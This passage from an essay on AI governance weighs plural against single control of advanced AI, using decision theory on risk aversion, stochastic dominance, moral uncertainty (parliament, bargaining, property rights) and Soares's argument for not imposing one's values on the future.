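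In the 10 percent example, the same chooser values single control at 0.1², or 0.01, and a certain tenth at 0.1. A single ruler would need a 32 percent chance of having good values to break even, as with the square-root value function. But the argument about aliens affects only the reason based on a concave value function. Adding a known amount of good elsewhere in the universe can make that function closer to linear, but in Buchak's formula it adds the same constant to both options and leaves the comparison between them unchanged.

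Many economists and philosophers deny that this kind of risk aversion is rational. They accept rules for consistent preferences which imply that a rational person maximizes expected utility, and some worry that people who break these rules will accept a series of bets that is sure to lose. Buchak replies that risk-averse people have consistent goals and choose sensible means to them, and that none of the standard arguments shows that only expected utility maximizers are rational.

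Part of the dispute is about how to measure value. Forethought defines value through gambles, so an ideal future is more than twice as good as another future exactly when an even chance of the ideal future or extinction is better than the other future for certain. On this definition nobody can be averse to risks in value, because any dislike of a gamble raises the value of the safe option. The definition still leaves open how much each future is worth, and value may well be concave in the share of control.

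A person who dislikes risk need not accept every measure that prevents a catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a case in which governments could form a strong world government to stop terrorists from using biological weapons. This would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero, but authoritarian control and the loss of diversity would make every later period 5 percent worse. The expected value is 0.99 without the world government, compared with a certain 0.95 with it. A chooser with r(P) = P² still rejects the world government, because 0.99² is 0.98. The exponent would have to be at least about 5.1 for someone to accept it, and such a person would give up an even chance of seeing 100 new birds for a certainty of seeing 3.

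### Risk aversion and extinction

Risk aversion may imply far more than a preference for plural control. Pettigrew applies Buchak's theory to a choice between two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund makes human extinction slightly less likely, and the Quiet End Foundation makes a painless extinction slightly more likely. He measures the future's value as total human pleasure minus pain.

In his model, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a billion years of extraordinary happiness, and a 1 in 10 million chance of a billion years of equally intense misery. He suggests that the misery might come about because a small oligarchy had enslaved everyone else. There is also a 1 percent chance of extinction within a century, and nearly all the remaining probability goes to futures that are mediocre or fairly short. Since the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, someone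 who goes by expected value should support the Happy Future Fund.

If r(P) is P to the power of 1.5, the chooser is moderately risk-averse and would accept about 35 birds for certain in place of an even chance of 100 or none. The chance of the happy future then counts as if it were about 1 in 32 million, and the chance of the miserable one as if it were about 1 in 7 million. The misery now outweighs the happiness by nearly five to one, so this chooser should support the Quiet End Foundation.

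Pettigrew doesn't conclude that people should hasten extinction. He thinks many readers will treat the result as a reason to reject one of the assumptions, and he remains agnostic. The argument's conclusion holds for any probability of near-term extinction, but it depends on other numbers. At this level of risk aversion, it reverses if art, science and other achievements make the happy future more than 2.5 times as valuable. It can also reverse if the Happy Future Fund improves the odds of a good future as well as preventing extinction.

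Risk aversion also makes single control look worse, even to people who accept its defenders' odds. Given a 5 percent chance of a terrible future and a 95 percent chance of a good one, a risk-neutral chooser could accept the gamble if the terrible future were up to 19 times as bad as the good one was good. With Pettigrew's moderate risk aversion, the limit falls to about 12.5 times. But the same reasoning applies to any arrangement that carries some chance of lasting misery, including plural control. Anyone who uses it to reject a single ruler should be able to explain why it doesn't also lead to Pettigrew's conclusion.

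### Whose attitude to risk should count?

Sheila can decide how much risk to take with her own birthday, but whoever decides how to divide control of AI takes risks for everyone. People who agree about all the facts and values may still disagree about how much risk to take.

Pettigrew imagines eight climbers on one rope. Their leader must decide immediately whether to go on or turn back. Going on might get them all to the summit or might injure them all badly. The climbers agree on how good reaching the summit would be and how bad the injuries would be. Three are more averse to risk than the others and would turn back, but the other five would go on. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back anyway.

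Buchak has proposed a stricter principle: when we decide for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. Pettigrew thinks this goes too far, since it would forbid a risk even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the person would object. He thinks governments should be allowed to build nuclear power stations, for example, even though some reasonable people think the danger outweighs the benefits. He would give cautious people extra weight without letting them decide everything, and only when somebody might be harmed. He sees nothing wrong with taking a cautious friend on holiday to a city that might be merely good or might be wonderful, since neither outcome would harm the friend.

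The amount of extra weight given to cautious people can decide the question. Suppose that selection gives a single ruler a 15 percent chance of having good values, while plural control still guarantees a 10 percent share. Suppose also that five of eight people are risk-neutral and value single control at 0.15, while the other three are cautious, with r(P) = P², and value it at 0.02. The plain average of their valuations is 0.102, just above the 0.1 for plural control. If the three cautious people count double, the average falls to 0.08, which favors plural control.

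Consulting the attitudes to risk of the people affected is also difficult because some of them don't exist yet. Different decisions about AI will lead to different future populations, with different attitudes. Pettigrew expects most people in any of these populations to be risk-averse, as most people are now. That may not hold if a ruler or an AI company can influence what kinds of people, or digital minds, come to exist.

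If one actor controls advanced AI, that actor's attitude to risk also governs every later gamble. A contest for supreme power probably favours people who take big risks, and a sole ruler who enjoys gambling could keep betting the whole future. When several actors share control, a gambler can usually lose only one share of it.

### Risk to the world and risk to one's own record

People who want to do good often prefer to be sure that they personally help. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues argue in *On the desire to make a difference* (2022) that this preference is very different from wanting to reduce risks to the world, and that it can make the world worse.

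In one of their examples, a coin flip affects how good the world will be. If the agent does nothing, the world will be worth 10 after heads and 0 after tails. Option A makes it worth 20 after heads and 10 after tails. Option B makes it worth 10 after heads and slightly more than 20, say 21, after tails. B is better for the world, because it offers an even chance of 10 or 21 instead of 10 or 20. But A is certain to add 10, while B adds either nothing or 21. Someone who is averse to risk in their own contribution may therefore choose A.

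B *stochastically dominates* A, which means that B gives at least as high a chance as A of reaching any given level of goodness, and a higher chance of reaching some levels. Greaves and colleagues argue that nobody who cares purely about the world would choose a dominated option. Forethought raises the same objection to capping the value that humanity adds to the universe, which someone might do to try to keep value concave despite the aliens.

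The problem gets worse when several people act this way. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but causes a little harm, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The two risky projects are linked so that exactly one will succeed. If both men want to be sure of making a difference, they both choose the safe project, and together they save four lives but cause some harm. If both had chosen the risky project, they would certainly have saved four lives and caused no harm.

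Under plural control, power-holders could be too cautious with their own shares of the future. Suppose each of a hundred power-holders can choose between a certain result of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2.2, and the gambles are independent. If all of them gamble, the expected average is 1.1, with a standard deviation of only 0.11. If all of them choose the certain result, the average falls to 1 in exchange for removing a risk that was already small. If a sole ruler took the same gamble with everything, the standard deviation would be 1.1. Someone who is cautious about the future as a whole can therefore want power-holders to take such gambles with their own shares, provided that the risks really are independent.

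### When a gamble is the better option

Even a cautious person can have a reason to want a wide spread. Suppose humanity gets through the arrival of advanced AI only if the people in charge make decisions above some minimum quality, and that the quality of their decisions follows a bell curve. The chance of getting through depends on the average as well as the spread:

| Average quality | Standard deviation of 0.5 | Standard deviation of 2 |
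|---|---|---|
| 1 above the minimum | 98% | 69% |
| 1 below the minimum | 2% | 31% |

People should want a narrow spread of outcomes if they expect the usual course of events to end well, and a wide one if they expect disaster. They can therefore reach opposite conclusions about single control even if they agree on how much it widens the spread. Someone who thinks competing companies will almost certainly lose control of their AI may reasonably prefer to bet on one unusually careful leader, even if most possible leaders would be no better.

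The case for variance supports a real monopoly more than it supports a few companies that each answer to one powerful leader. When there are several companies, a reckless leader can push everyone toward more dangerous AI, but a careful one can't pause the whole industry, so variation between leaders adds more bad outcomes than good ones. A careful leader with complete control could stop everyone.

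A gamble can also be attractive when the safe option is pleasant but falls far short of what is possible. Forethought calls a future a "eutopia" if it has at least 90 percent of the value of the best that humanity could realistically achieve. It argues that on most plausible moral views, many futures that seem wonderful would have less than half of that value. If so, we should prefer a 60 percent chance of eutopia and a 40 percent chance of extinction to the certainty of one of these futures.

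Forethought adds that hoping for a gamble doesn't give someone the right to take it. Someone could believe the 60–40 gamble has the higher value and still think it would be very wrong to impose it on everyone else. This matters a great deal for control of AI because a person who sets out to become sole ruler is choosing the gamble for billions of people who didn't agree to it.

Whether the gamble even has the higher value depends on the shape of value. *No Easy Eutopia* compares a safe option with a bold one. The safe option has a 90 percent chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5 percent chance of eutopia and a 5 percent chance of extinction. The bold option has a 70 percent chance of eutopia, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia. If the eutopia and the dystopia are the best and worst futures that could realistically happen, the essay's illustrative numbers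 for three moral views give these values:

| Moral view | Safe option | Bold option |
|---|---|---|
| Value has no limit in either direction | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Value has both an upper and a lower limit | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Value has only an upper limit | 0.77 | −999 |

On the first view, the common-sense utopia is worth almost nothing because it uses so little of the universe, so the bold option is far better. On the third, the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best one is good, so a 10 percent chance of it outweighs everything else. Choosing without knowing which view is right is a separate problem, since the answer depends on how one compares value between them.

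Moral views that make the safe option look poor also make the bet on a single ruler harder to win. On the unlimited view, a kind ruler who makes everyone on Earth comfortable but leaves the galaxies alone has achieved almost nothing. The ruler must also want something close to the best use of the whole universe, so the optimists' claim that a single ruler has a 90 to 99 percent chance of producing a good or very good future is irrelevant.

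MacAskill guesses that if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve 5 to 10 percent of the best possible value, leaving aside the risk of enormous suffering. If plural control would achieve that much, a risk-neutral person with an unlimited view should bet on a single ruler only if that ruler has more than a 5 to 10 percent chance of producing a nearly ideal future. If the ruler were picked at random, at least one person in twenty would have to be what Forethought calls a bodhisattva. That is near the top of Forethought's range of one in a million to one in four, and if such people were that common, plural control would probably do better too.

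## Uncertainty about which values are correct

In the earlier examples, 10 percent of candidates had good values and the difficulty was telling which ones. But choosing a candidate can be a gamble even when everyone knows their values. Suppose everyone knows that a candidate sincerely believes only pleasure matters. Giving this person control of advanced AI is still risky for anyone who isn't sure that belief is correct.

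*Moral uncertainty* means not knowing which moral view is correct, as distinct from not knowing facts about the world. Adding power-holders doesn't reduce it if they all hold the same view, so dividing control among people with different views seems a natural response. Whether moral uncertainty supports this depends on how people should act when they don't know which view is right.

### Weighing each view by its probability

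The simplest rule is to follow whichever moral view seems most likely to be correct. One problem is that the result depends on how people count views. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of someone who is 90 percent sure that some form of utilitarianism is right, meaning that people should produce as much well-being as possible. The other 10 percent goes to egoism, the view that people should serve only their own interests. But this person finds ten versions of utilitarianism equally plausible, so each version gets 9 percent and the rule selects egoism.

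The rule also ignores compromises. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes Rebecca, who thinks it equally likely that a good life consists of pleasure or of self-realization. She can choose a life of decadence, one of secluded study, or a middle path with just one fewer cocktail than the first and one fewer morning of contemplation than the second. The middle path is clearly the sensible choice, even though neither theory ranks it best.

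MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that people should *maximize expected choiceworthiness*, which treats moral uncertainty like any other kind of uncertainty. Choiceworthiness is how good an option is according to a particular moral view. An option's expected choiceworthiness is the sum of its choiceworthiness on each view, weighted by one's *credence* in that view, which is how likely one thinks the view is to be correct.

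We can assign a probability to a moral view even if it has always been either true or false. The claim that the thousandth digit of π is 7 is also either true or false, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is 7.

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in one moral view and 0.4 in another, and has to divide the world's resources between them. The two views want completely different things, and each assigns a value of 1 to getting everything and 0 to getting nothing. Let x be the share that goes to the first view. If value is proportional to resources on both views, then

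expected value = 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x

The expected value increases with x, so the first view should get all the resources, which gives an expected value of 0.60. Dividing them in proportion to the credences would give 0.52.

Now suppose that value is the square root of the resources on both views. Then

expected value = 0.6√x + 0.4√(1 − x)

The division is best when shifting a little more to either view would gain nothing. At that point, (1 − x)/x equals (0.4/0.6)², so x is 9/13, or about 69 percent. The expected value is 0.72, compared with 0.60 if the first view gets everything.

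Moral uncertainty alone doesn't require anyone to diversify. Someone unsure between two views may still do best by backing one of them completely, unless value is concave, as in the previous section.

Risk aversion can also justify dividing the resources. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord assume risk neutrality for simplicity, but think that if Buchak's risk-weighted theory is right for ordinary uncertainty, it is right for moral uncertainty too. With the risk function r(P) = P², a person with these credences should divide the resources equally even when value is proportional to resources. An equal division guarantees a value of 0.5, while giving everything to the first view has a risk-weighted value of only 0.6², or 0.36.

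These calculations assume that getting everything is equally valuable on both views. If twice as much is at stake on the second view, its expected value becomes 0.4 × 2, or 0.8, and it gets everything if value is proportional to the share received. It is often unclear how to make such comparisons. For example, it is hard to say how many ruined holidays are as bad by a utilitarian's standards as one broken promise is by the standards of someone who thinks promises are sacred.

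The method can also let a very unlikely view take over. If value is proportional to resources, a view with a credence of 1 percent gets all the resources when more than 99 times as much is at stake under that view. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give the example of Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't suffer but devotes nearly all her time and money to helping them because there are about 10 billion billion of them. In a dispute over who should control AI, this reasoning would favour whoever makes the most extravagant claims about what is at stake.

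### Giving each view a share of the influence

Some philosophers prefer methods that give each moral view influence in proportion to its credence. Newberry and Ord develop Bostrom's idea of a *moral parliament*. A person with credence 0.6 in one view and 0.4 in another imagines a parliament with 60 delegates for the first and 40 for the second, and does what the parliament decides. The number of delegates depends only on credence, not on how much is at stake according to each view.

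A simple majority vote would let the first view win every time. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest that the delegates negotiate as if a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Even the 60 delegates then have a reason to compromise, because they believe they have a 40 percent chance of losing everything. After the negotiations, however, the option with the most votes wins. Real power-holders, unlike these imaginary delegates, would discover that there is no lottery.

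In the square-root case, the lottery is worth 0.6 to the first view and 0.4 to the second. Both would prefer any division that gives the first between 36 and 84 percent of the resources to the lottery. When value is proportional to resources, no division is better than the lottery for both, so the delegates may not compromise. If they don't, the first view gets everything.

The main objection to the parliament is that its preferences can be circular. Suppose three equally likely views rank three plans, from best to worst, as A, B, C for the first view, B, C, A for the second, and C, A, B for the third. Two of the three views then rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. Someone who makes these choices one at a time could end up with a series of decisions that every view ranks below another available series. Negotiating every decision at once would avoid this, but nobody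 could work out the result.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt examine a more precise method based on bargaining theory. Let u₁ and u₂ be the value of an option on each view, and d₁ and d₂ the value of what happens if they fail to agree. With credences p₁ and p₂, the best option is the one that maximizes

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

If both views would get nothing without an agreement, the solution is a 60–40 division, whether value is proportional to resources or to their square root. But the result depends heavily on what each view would get without an agreement. If value is proportional to resources and the second view would get 30 percent anyway, it ends up with 58 percent, although it is less likely to be right. Real power-holders may know what would happen if their talks failed, such as a war that one side would probably win. Moral views in one person's head have no equivalent outcome, so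 somebody has to invent one to calculate the division.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's main objection is that this method doesn't reliably favor sharing. When value is proportional to resources, it rates a 60–40 division the same as a lottery that gives the first view a 60 percent chance of getting everything and the second a 40 percent chance. Applied to control of AI, it would rate picking one of two dictators by lot as highly as having them share power. Most people who want to divide resources between moral views probably wouldn't accept a lottery instead.

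The method can also give different answers depending on whether someone makes decisions separately or together. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to spend a million dollars on helping homeless people or on preventing human extinction. She is evenly split between two moral views. Under the first, she should kill the one person and fund extinction prevention, but the funding decision matters much more. Under the second, she should do the opposite in both cases, but not killing matters much more. If she considers both decisions together, the method recommends not killing and funding extinction prevention, which nearly satisfies both views. If she considers them separately, it recommends flipping a coin for each. She then has a 25 percent chance of killing someone and neglecting extinction, which is terrible under both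 views.

They tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness.

Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* is closest to plural control. It divides a person's resources among moral views in proportion to the person's credence in each, and each share is then used as that view recommends. For example, if the person has 60 percent credence in one view and 40 percent in another, the first gets 60 percent of the resources and the second gets 40 percent.

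One objection to a 60–40 split between two views is that it ignores how much is at stake on each. If a decision is trivial on the first view and a matter of life and death on the second, sticking to 60–40 seems wrong. Lloyd also considers trades and contracts between views, which could help. Another objection is that some decisions can't be divided. A ruler who wiped out 60 percent of a species would not satisfy both those who want it gone and those who think it sacred.

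The table shows what each method implies in the example.

| Method | First view's share if value is proportional to resources | First view's share if value is the square root of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the likeliest view | 100% | 100% |
| Maximize expected choiceworthiness | 100% | 69% |
| The same, with r(P) = P² | 50% | 50% |
| Moral parliament | 100% if nobody compromises | Between 36% and 84% |
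| Bargaining, with nothing if talks fail | 60%, or a lottery | 60% |
| Property rights | 60% | 60% |

### A single ruler could do the same

All of these methods were designed for one person deciding alone, which is a serious problem for arguing from moral uncertainty to plural control. A sole ruler with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 could give 31 percent of the resources to the second view and achieve the same 0.72 without having to negotiate or risk a war. Plural control has an advantage only if a ruler wouldn't make this division, or if others couldn't rely on it to last.

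A humane ruler might easily accommodate moral views they are unsure about. Forethought's essay on moral convergence points out that a small fraction of the universe could be enough to satisfy some moral views almost completely. A ruler who thought there was a 5 percent chance that wilderness has value in itself could set aside a few thousand planets and hardly miss them.

But moral uncertainty gives people a reason to hedge only if they want to do whatever is best. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish this motive from wanting some particular thing that one believes is best. Two people might both devote themselves to helping the poor, but one would switch to another cause if she learned that it was better, while the other simply wants to help the poor. Uncertainty about which cause is best gives the first person a reason to divide her resources, but not the second. A ruler who wants to glorify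 the nation may likewise have no reason to hedge.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people today are closer to the second type. You would probably still buy your partner a birthday present even if you suspected that, after thousands of years of moral reflection, you would spend the money on strangers. Arguments that would persuade someone after a million years may also fail to persuade them in an afternoon, even with an excellent AI adviser. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

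A ruler who wants to hedge could still be overconfident. The table uses the square-root example and assumes the evidence supports credences of 0.6 and 0.4.

| Who decides | First view's share | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| A ruler who is 60 percent sure of the first view | 69% | 0.72 |
| A ruler who is 80 percent sure | 94% | 0.68 |
| A ruler who is 99 percent sure | 99.99% | 0.60 |
| Two equal power-holders, each certain of a different view | 50% | 0.71 |

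A single ruler doesn't need perfect humility to benefit from hedging between values. One who is moderately overconfident still gets most of the benefit, but one who is 99 percent sure gets almost none. Two fanatics who disagree and leave each other alone do nearly as well as one wise ruler, so plural control can produce a hedge without anyone being humble.

Sharing control works only if the people who share it have different views. If a hundred people share control equally and 99 of them are certain of the first view, the expected value is about 0.64. A group of like-minded colleagues might do worse than one ruler who is unsure.

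A sole ruler's division between the two views also might not last. If the ruler has a 1 percent chance each year of taking back the second view's share, that share has only a 37 percent chance of surviving for a century. A ruler might also serve the second view badly unintentionally. An atheist king who builds a cathedral in case God exists may get the number of altars wrong, and he has little reason to find out. Believers who control their own share would be more careful.

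The ruler could solve both problems by permanently giving the second view's share to people who believe in it. But that would end single control, because they would hold power the ruler couldn't override. If the ruler keeps the power to take everything back, everyone else has to trust the ruler never to use it.

A sole ruler who funds a second moral view can withdraw the funding if that view turns out to be monstrous, while actors who share power equally may be unable to stop it. The argument for plural control is therefore strongest if rulers are more likely to become overconfident or break their promises than to discover that a view they protect is monstrous. The evidence on selection and power in the earlier sections gives some reason to worry about the ruler, but it doesn't measure these risks.

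### An actor who is sure of their own values

A ruler's values are a random draw to everyone else, but the ruler may feel no uncertainty about them. In the 10 percent example, someone certain that their values are good expects their own rule to produce a value of 1, with no spread. Sharing control with a large random group would produce about 0.1. Telling this person that single control is a high-variance bet will not change their mind, because they think they already know the result.

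One reply is that other people are just as confident. Suppose ten candidates are each 95 percent sure that their own moral view is right, and no two of the views are compatible. At most one candidate is right, so at least nine are wrong despite their confidence. If the candidates are equally intelligent, informed and honest, none has a good reason to think they are the exception. Each should be no more than about 10 percent confident, and should therefore see their own rule as a random draw again.

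A confident actor may have an explanation for why the other nine candidates are mistaken, but that isn't much evidence that the explanation is correct, because the others probably have similar ones. The actor might say that the others aren't equals because they have thought less carefully or have an obvious interest in believing what they do. This is sometimes true, and people shouldn't become unsure that slavery is wrong because a slave owner disagrees.

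Even someone who is right about morality today can't be sure of staying right after a century of absolute power.

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a different reply to readers who conclude that, because moral agreement is hard to reach, they should gain as much power as possible. They compare two worlds. In the first, people would hardly ever converge on the same values, even in good conditions. In the second, a reasonably large share of humans, aliens and AIs would converge on the correct view and want to act on it.

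In the first world, suppose you have a billionth of all power, and the future is on track to be one hundred-millionth as valuable, by your standards, as it would be if you had all the power. If you spend your life seeking power and increase your share a hundredfold, the future's value rises to one millionth of what it would be under your complete control, a gain of roughly one part in a million.

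In the second world, suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving and achieves 10 percent of the possible value if it survives. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 adds 0.00001 × 0.1 of the possible value, which is also one part in a million. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that someone who devotes their life to the problem can do better than that. So unless people can multiply their power enormously, they should act mainly as if they live in the second world, where helping everyone matters more than gaining power.

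This answer works well for almost everybody but is weaker for the few people who could take control. Suppose the head of a leading AI company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of gaining all power. In the first world, trying is worth about 0.001 by that person's standards, a thousand times as much as in the original calculation. But that person is also unusually able to help. If they could raise humanity's chance of survival in the second world by one percentage point, that would be worth 0.01 × 0.1, or also 0.001. The comparison then depends on how likely each world is and how much the attempt to seize power would reduce the chance of survival.

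MacAskill and Moorhouse add what they call a much more debatable reason to focus on the second world. In the first, where there is nothing for everyone to converge on, MacAskill thinks his considered preferences would probably be closer to common sense, and he would probably care less about the distant universe. This wouldn't persuade someone who wants galaxies anyway, for example to fill them with statues of himself.

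### If there are no objective moral truths

If nothing is objectively right or wrong, "a ruler with good values" can't mean a ruler who has found the moral truth. On the simplest version of this view, an outcome is better for you just because you prefer it. A ruler's values are then good for you to the extent that they match yours, so the same ruler can be good for one person and bad for another.

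People could still be uncertain about their values, because they might not know what they would want after learning more and thinking longer. They could hedge between the possibilities as they would between moral theories. But the reply from disagreement is much weaker here. If ten candidates merely want different things, none of them is making a mistake, so disagreeing with the other nine gives none of them a reason to doubt their own values.

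The case for sharing power then becomes more like the case for a bargain. Suppose a hundred people with different values have an equal chance of winning complete control. If the value of an outcome to each person is proportional to the resources they get, a 1 percent chance of everything is worth the same as a guaranteed 1 percent share, so sharing is better for everyone if the contest destroys any resources. If the value is instead the square root of the fraction of resources they get, the guaranteed share is worth 0.1 and the chance of winning only 0.01, so sharing is ten times as good even if the contest destroys nothing.

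This argument doesn't depend on anyone being right about morality or caring about the others, but it fails for someone who expects to win. With proportional value, anyone with more than a 1 percent chance of winning would rather compete, and with the square root, the threshold is 10 percent. People are therefore most likely to agree to share power before it becomes clear who is ahead. Once one AI project has a large lead, its owner may see no reason to agree, and the others may have to rely on threats or on the owner's sense of fairness.

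An objective moral truth wouldn't necessarily make control by one ruler safer, since the ruler could learn it and not care. But it would let people ask whether a ruler is more likely than a group to find it. If there is no such truth, even a perfectly wise ruler may be no use to people with different values.

### Acting without deciding the future

Some AI researchers think a small group may have to take drastic action but shouldn't decide what the future looks like. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superhuman AI, made this argument in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration but doesn't expect one, so he thinks whoever can prevent AI from destroying the world will have to do it. He also thinks a committee would do it badly.

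Soares thinks that once the danger is over, this group should hand the larger questions to a process that leaves room for moral progress. Permanently fixing the Romans' values two thousand years ago would have been a tragedy, and he thinks the same would be true of any society's values today. He would put off every lasting decision until nobody is under pressure to make it quickly.

On this plan, one group has control for a while, but Soares says that if the job is done correctly, it shouldn't matter who does it. He guesses that an AI that worked out what he would want after learning more and reflecting would produce nearly the same future as one that did this for all of humanity, perhaps because he would want everyone to be consulted. If he is right about himself, giving him control would be a much smaller gamble than it looks.

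Soares also expects the people who succeed to be unusually trustworthy. He thinks making AI safe enough to end the danger requires a great deal of competence and good sense, and that people with those qualities are more likely to see why they shouldn't impose their own values. As far as he knew, every serious researcher on the problem was trying to avoid imposing theirs. But these researchers may not end up in control, because company owners and governments can overrule or replace them. If they do, having power might change them.

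A commenter on the post objected that no process for deciding the future is neutral. Someone has to choose whose values count, how people should reflect and which changes of mind are improvements, and the chooser's own values will influence those choices. The commenter didn't think the project was hopeless, since some processes are much better than others, but thought its designers should admit this influence.

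Another commenter replied that people are likely to agree on the questions that matter most, such as whether slavery is wrong. They may never agree on whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla, but they don't need to, because everyone can choose their own. The first commenter answered that their concern was how designers would work out what people would want, since there are many ways to do this and they might give different results even for the same group.

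If this objection is right, Soares's plan reduces the gamble but doesn't remove it. A group that designs a process for billions of people leaves much more undecided than a group that designs the future itself. But if nobody else can reject or change the process, the outcome still depends partly on one group's judgment about how everyone should decide.
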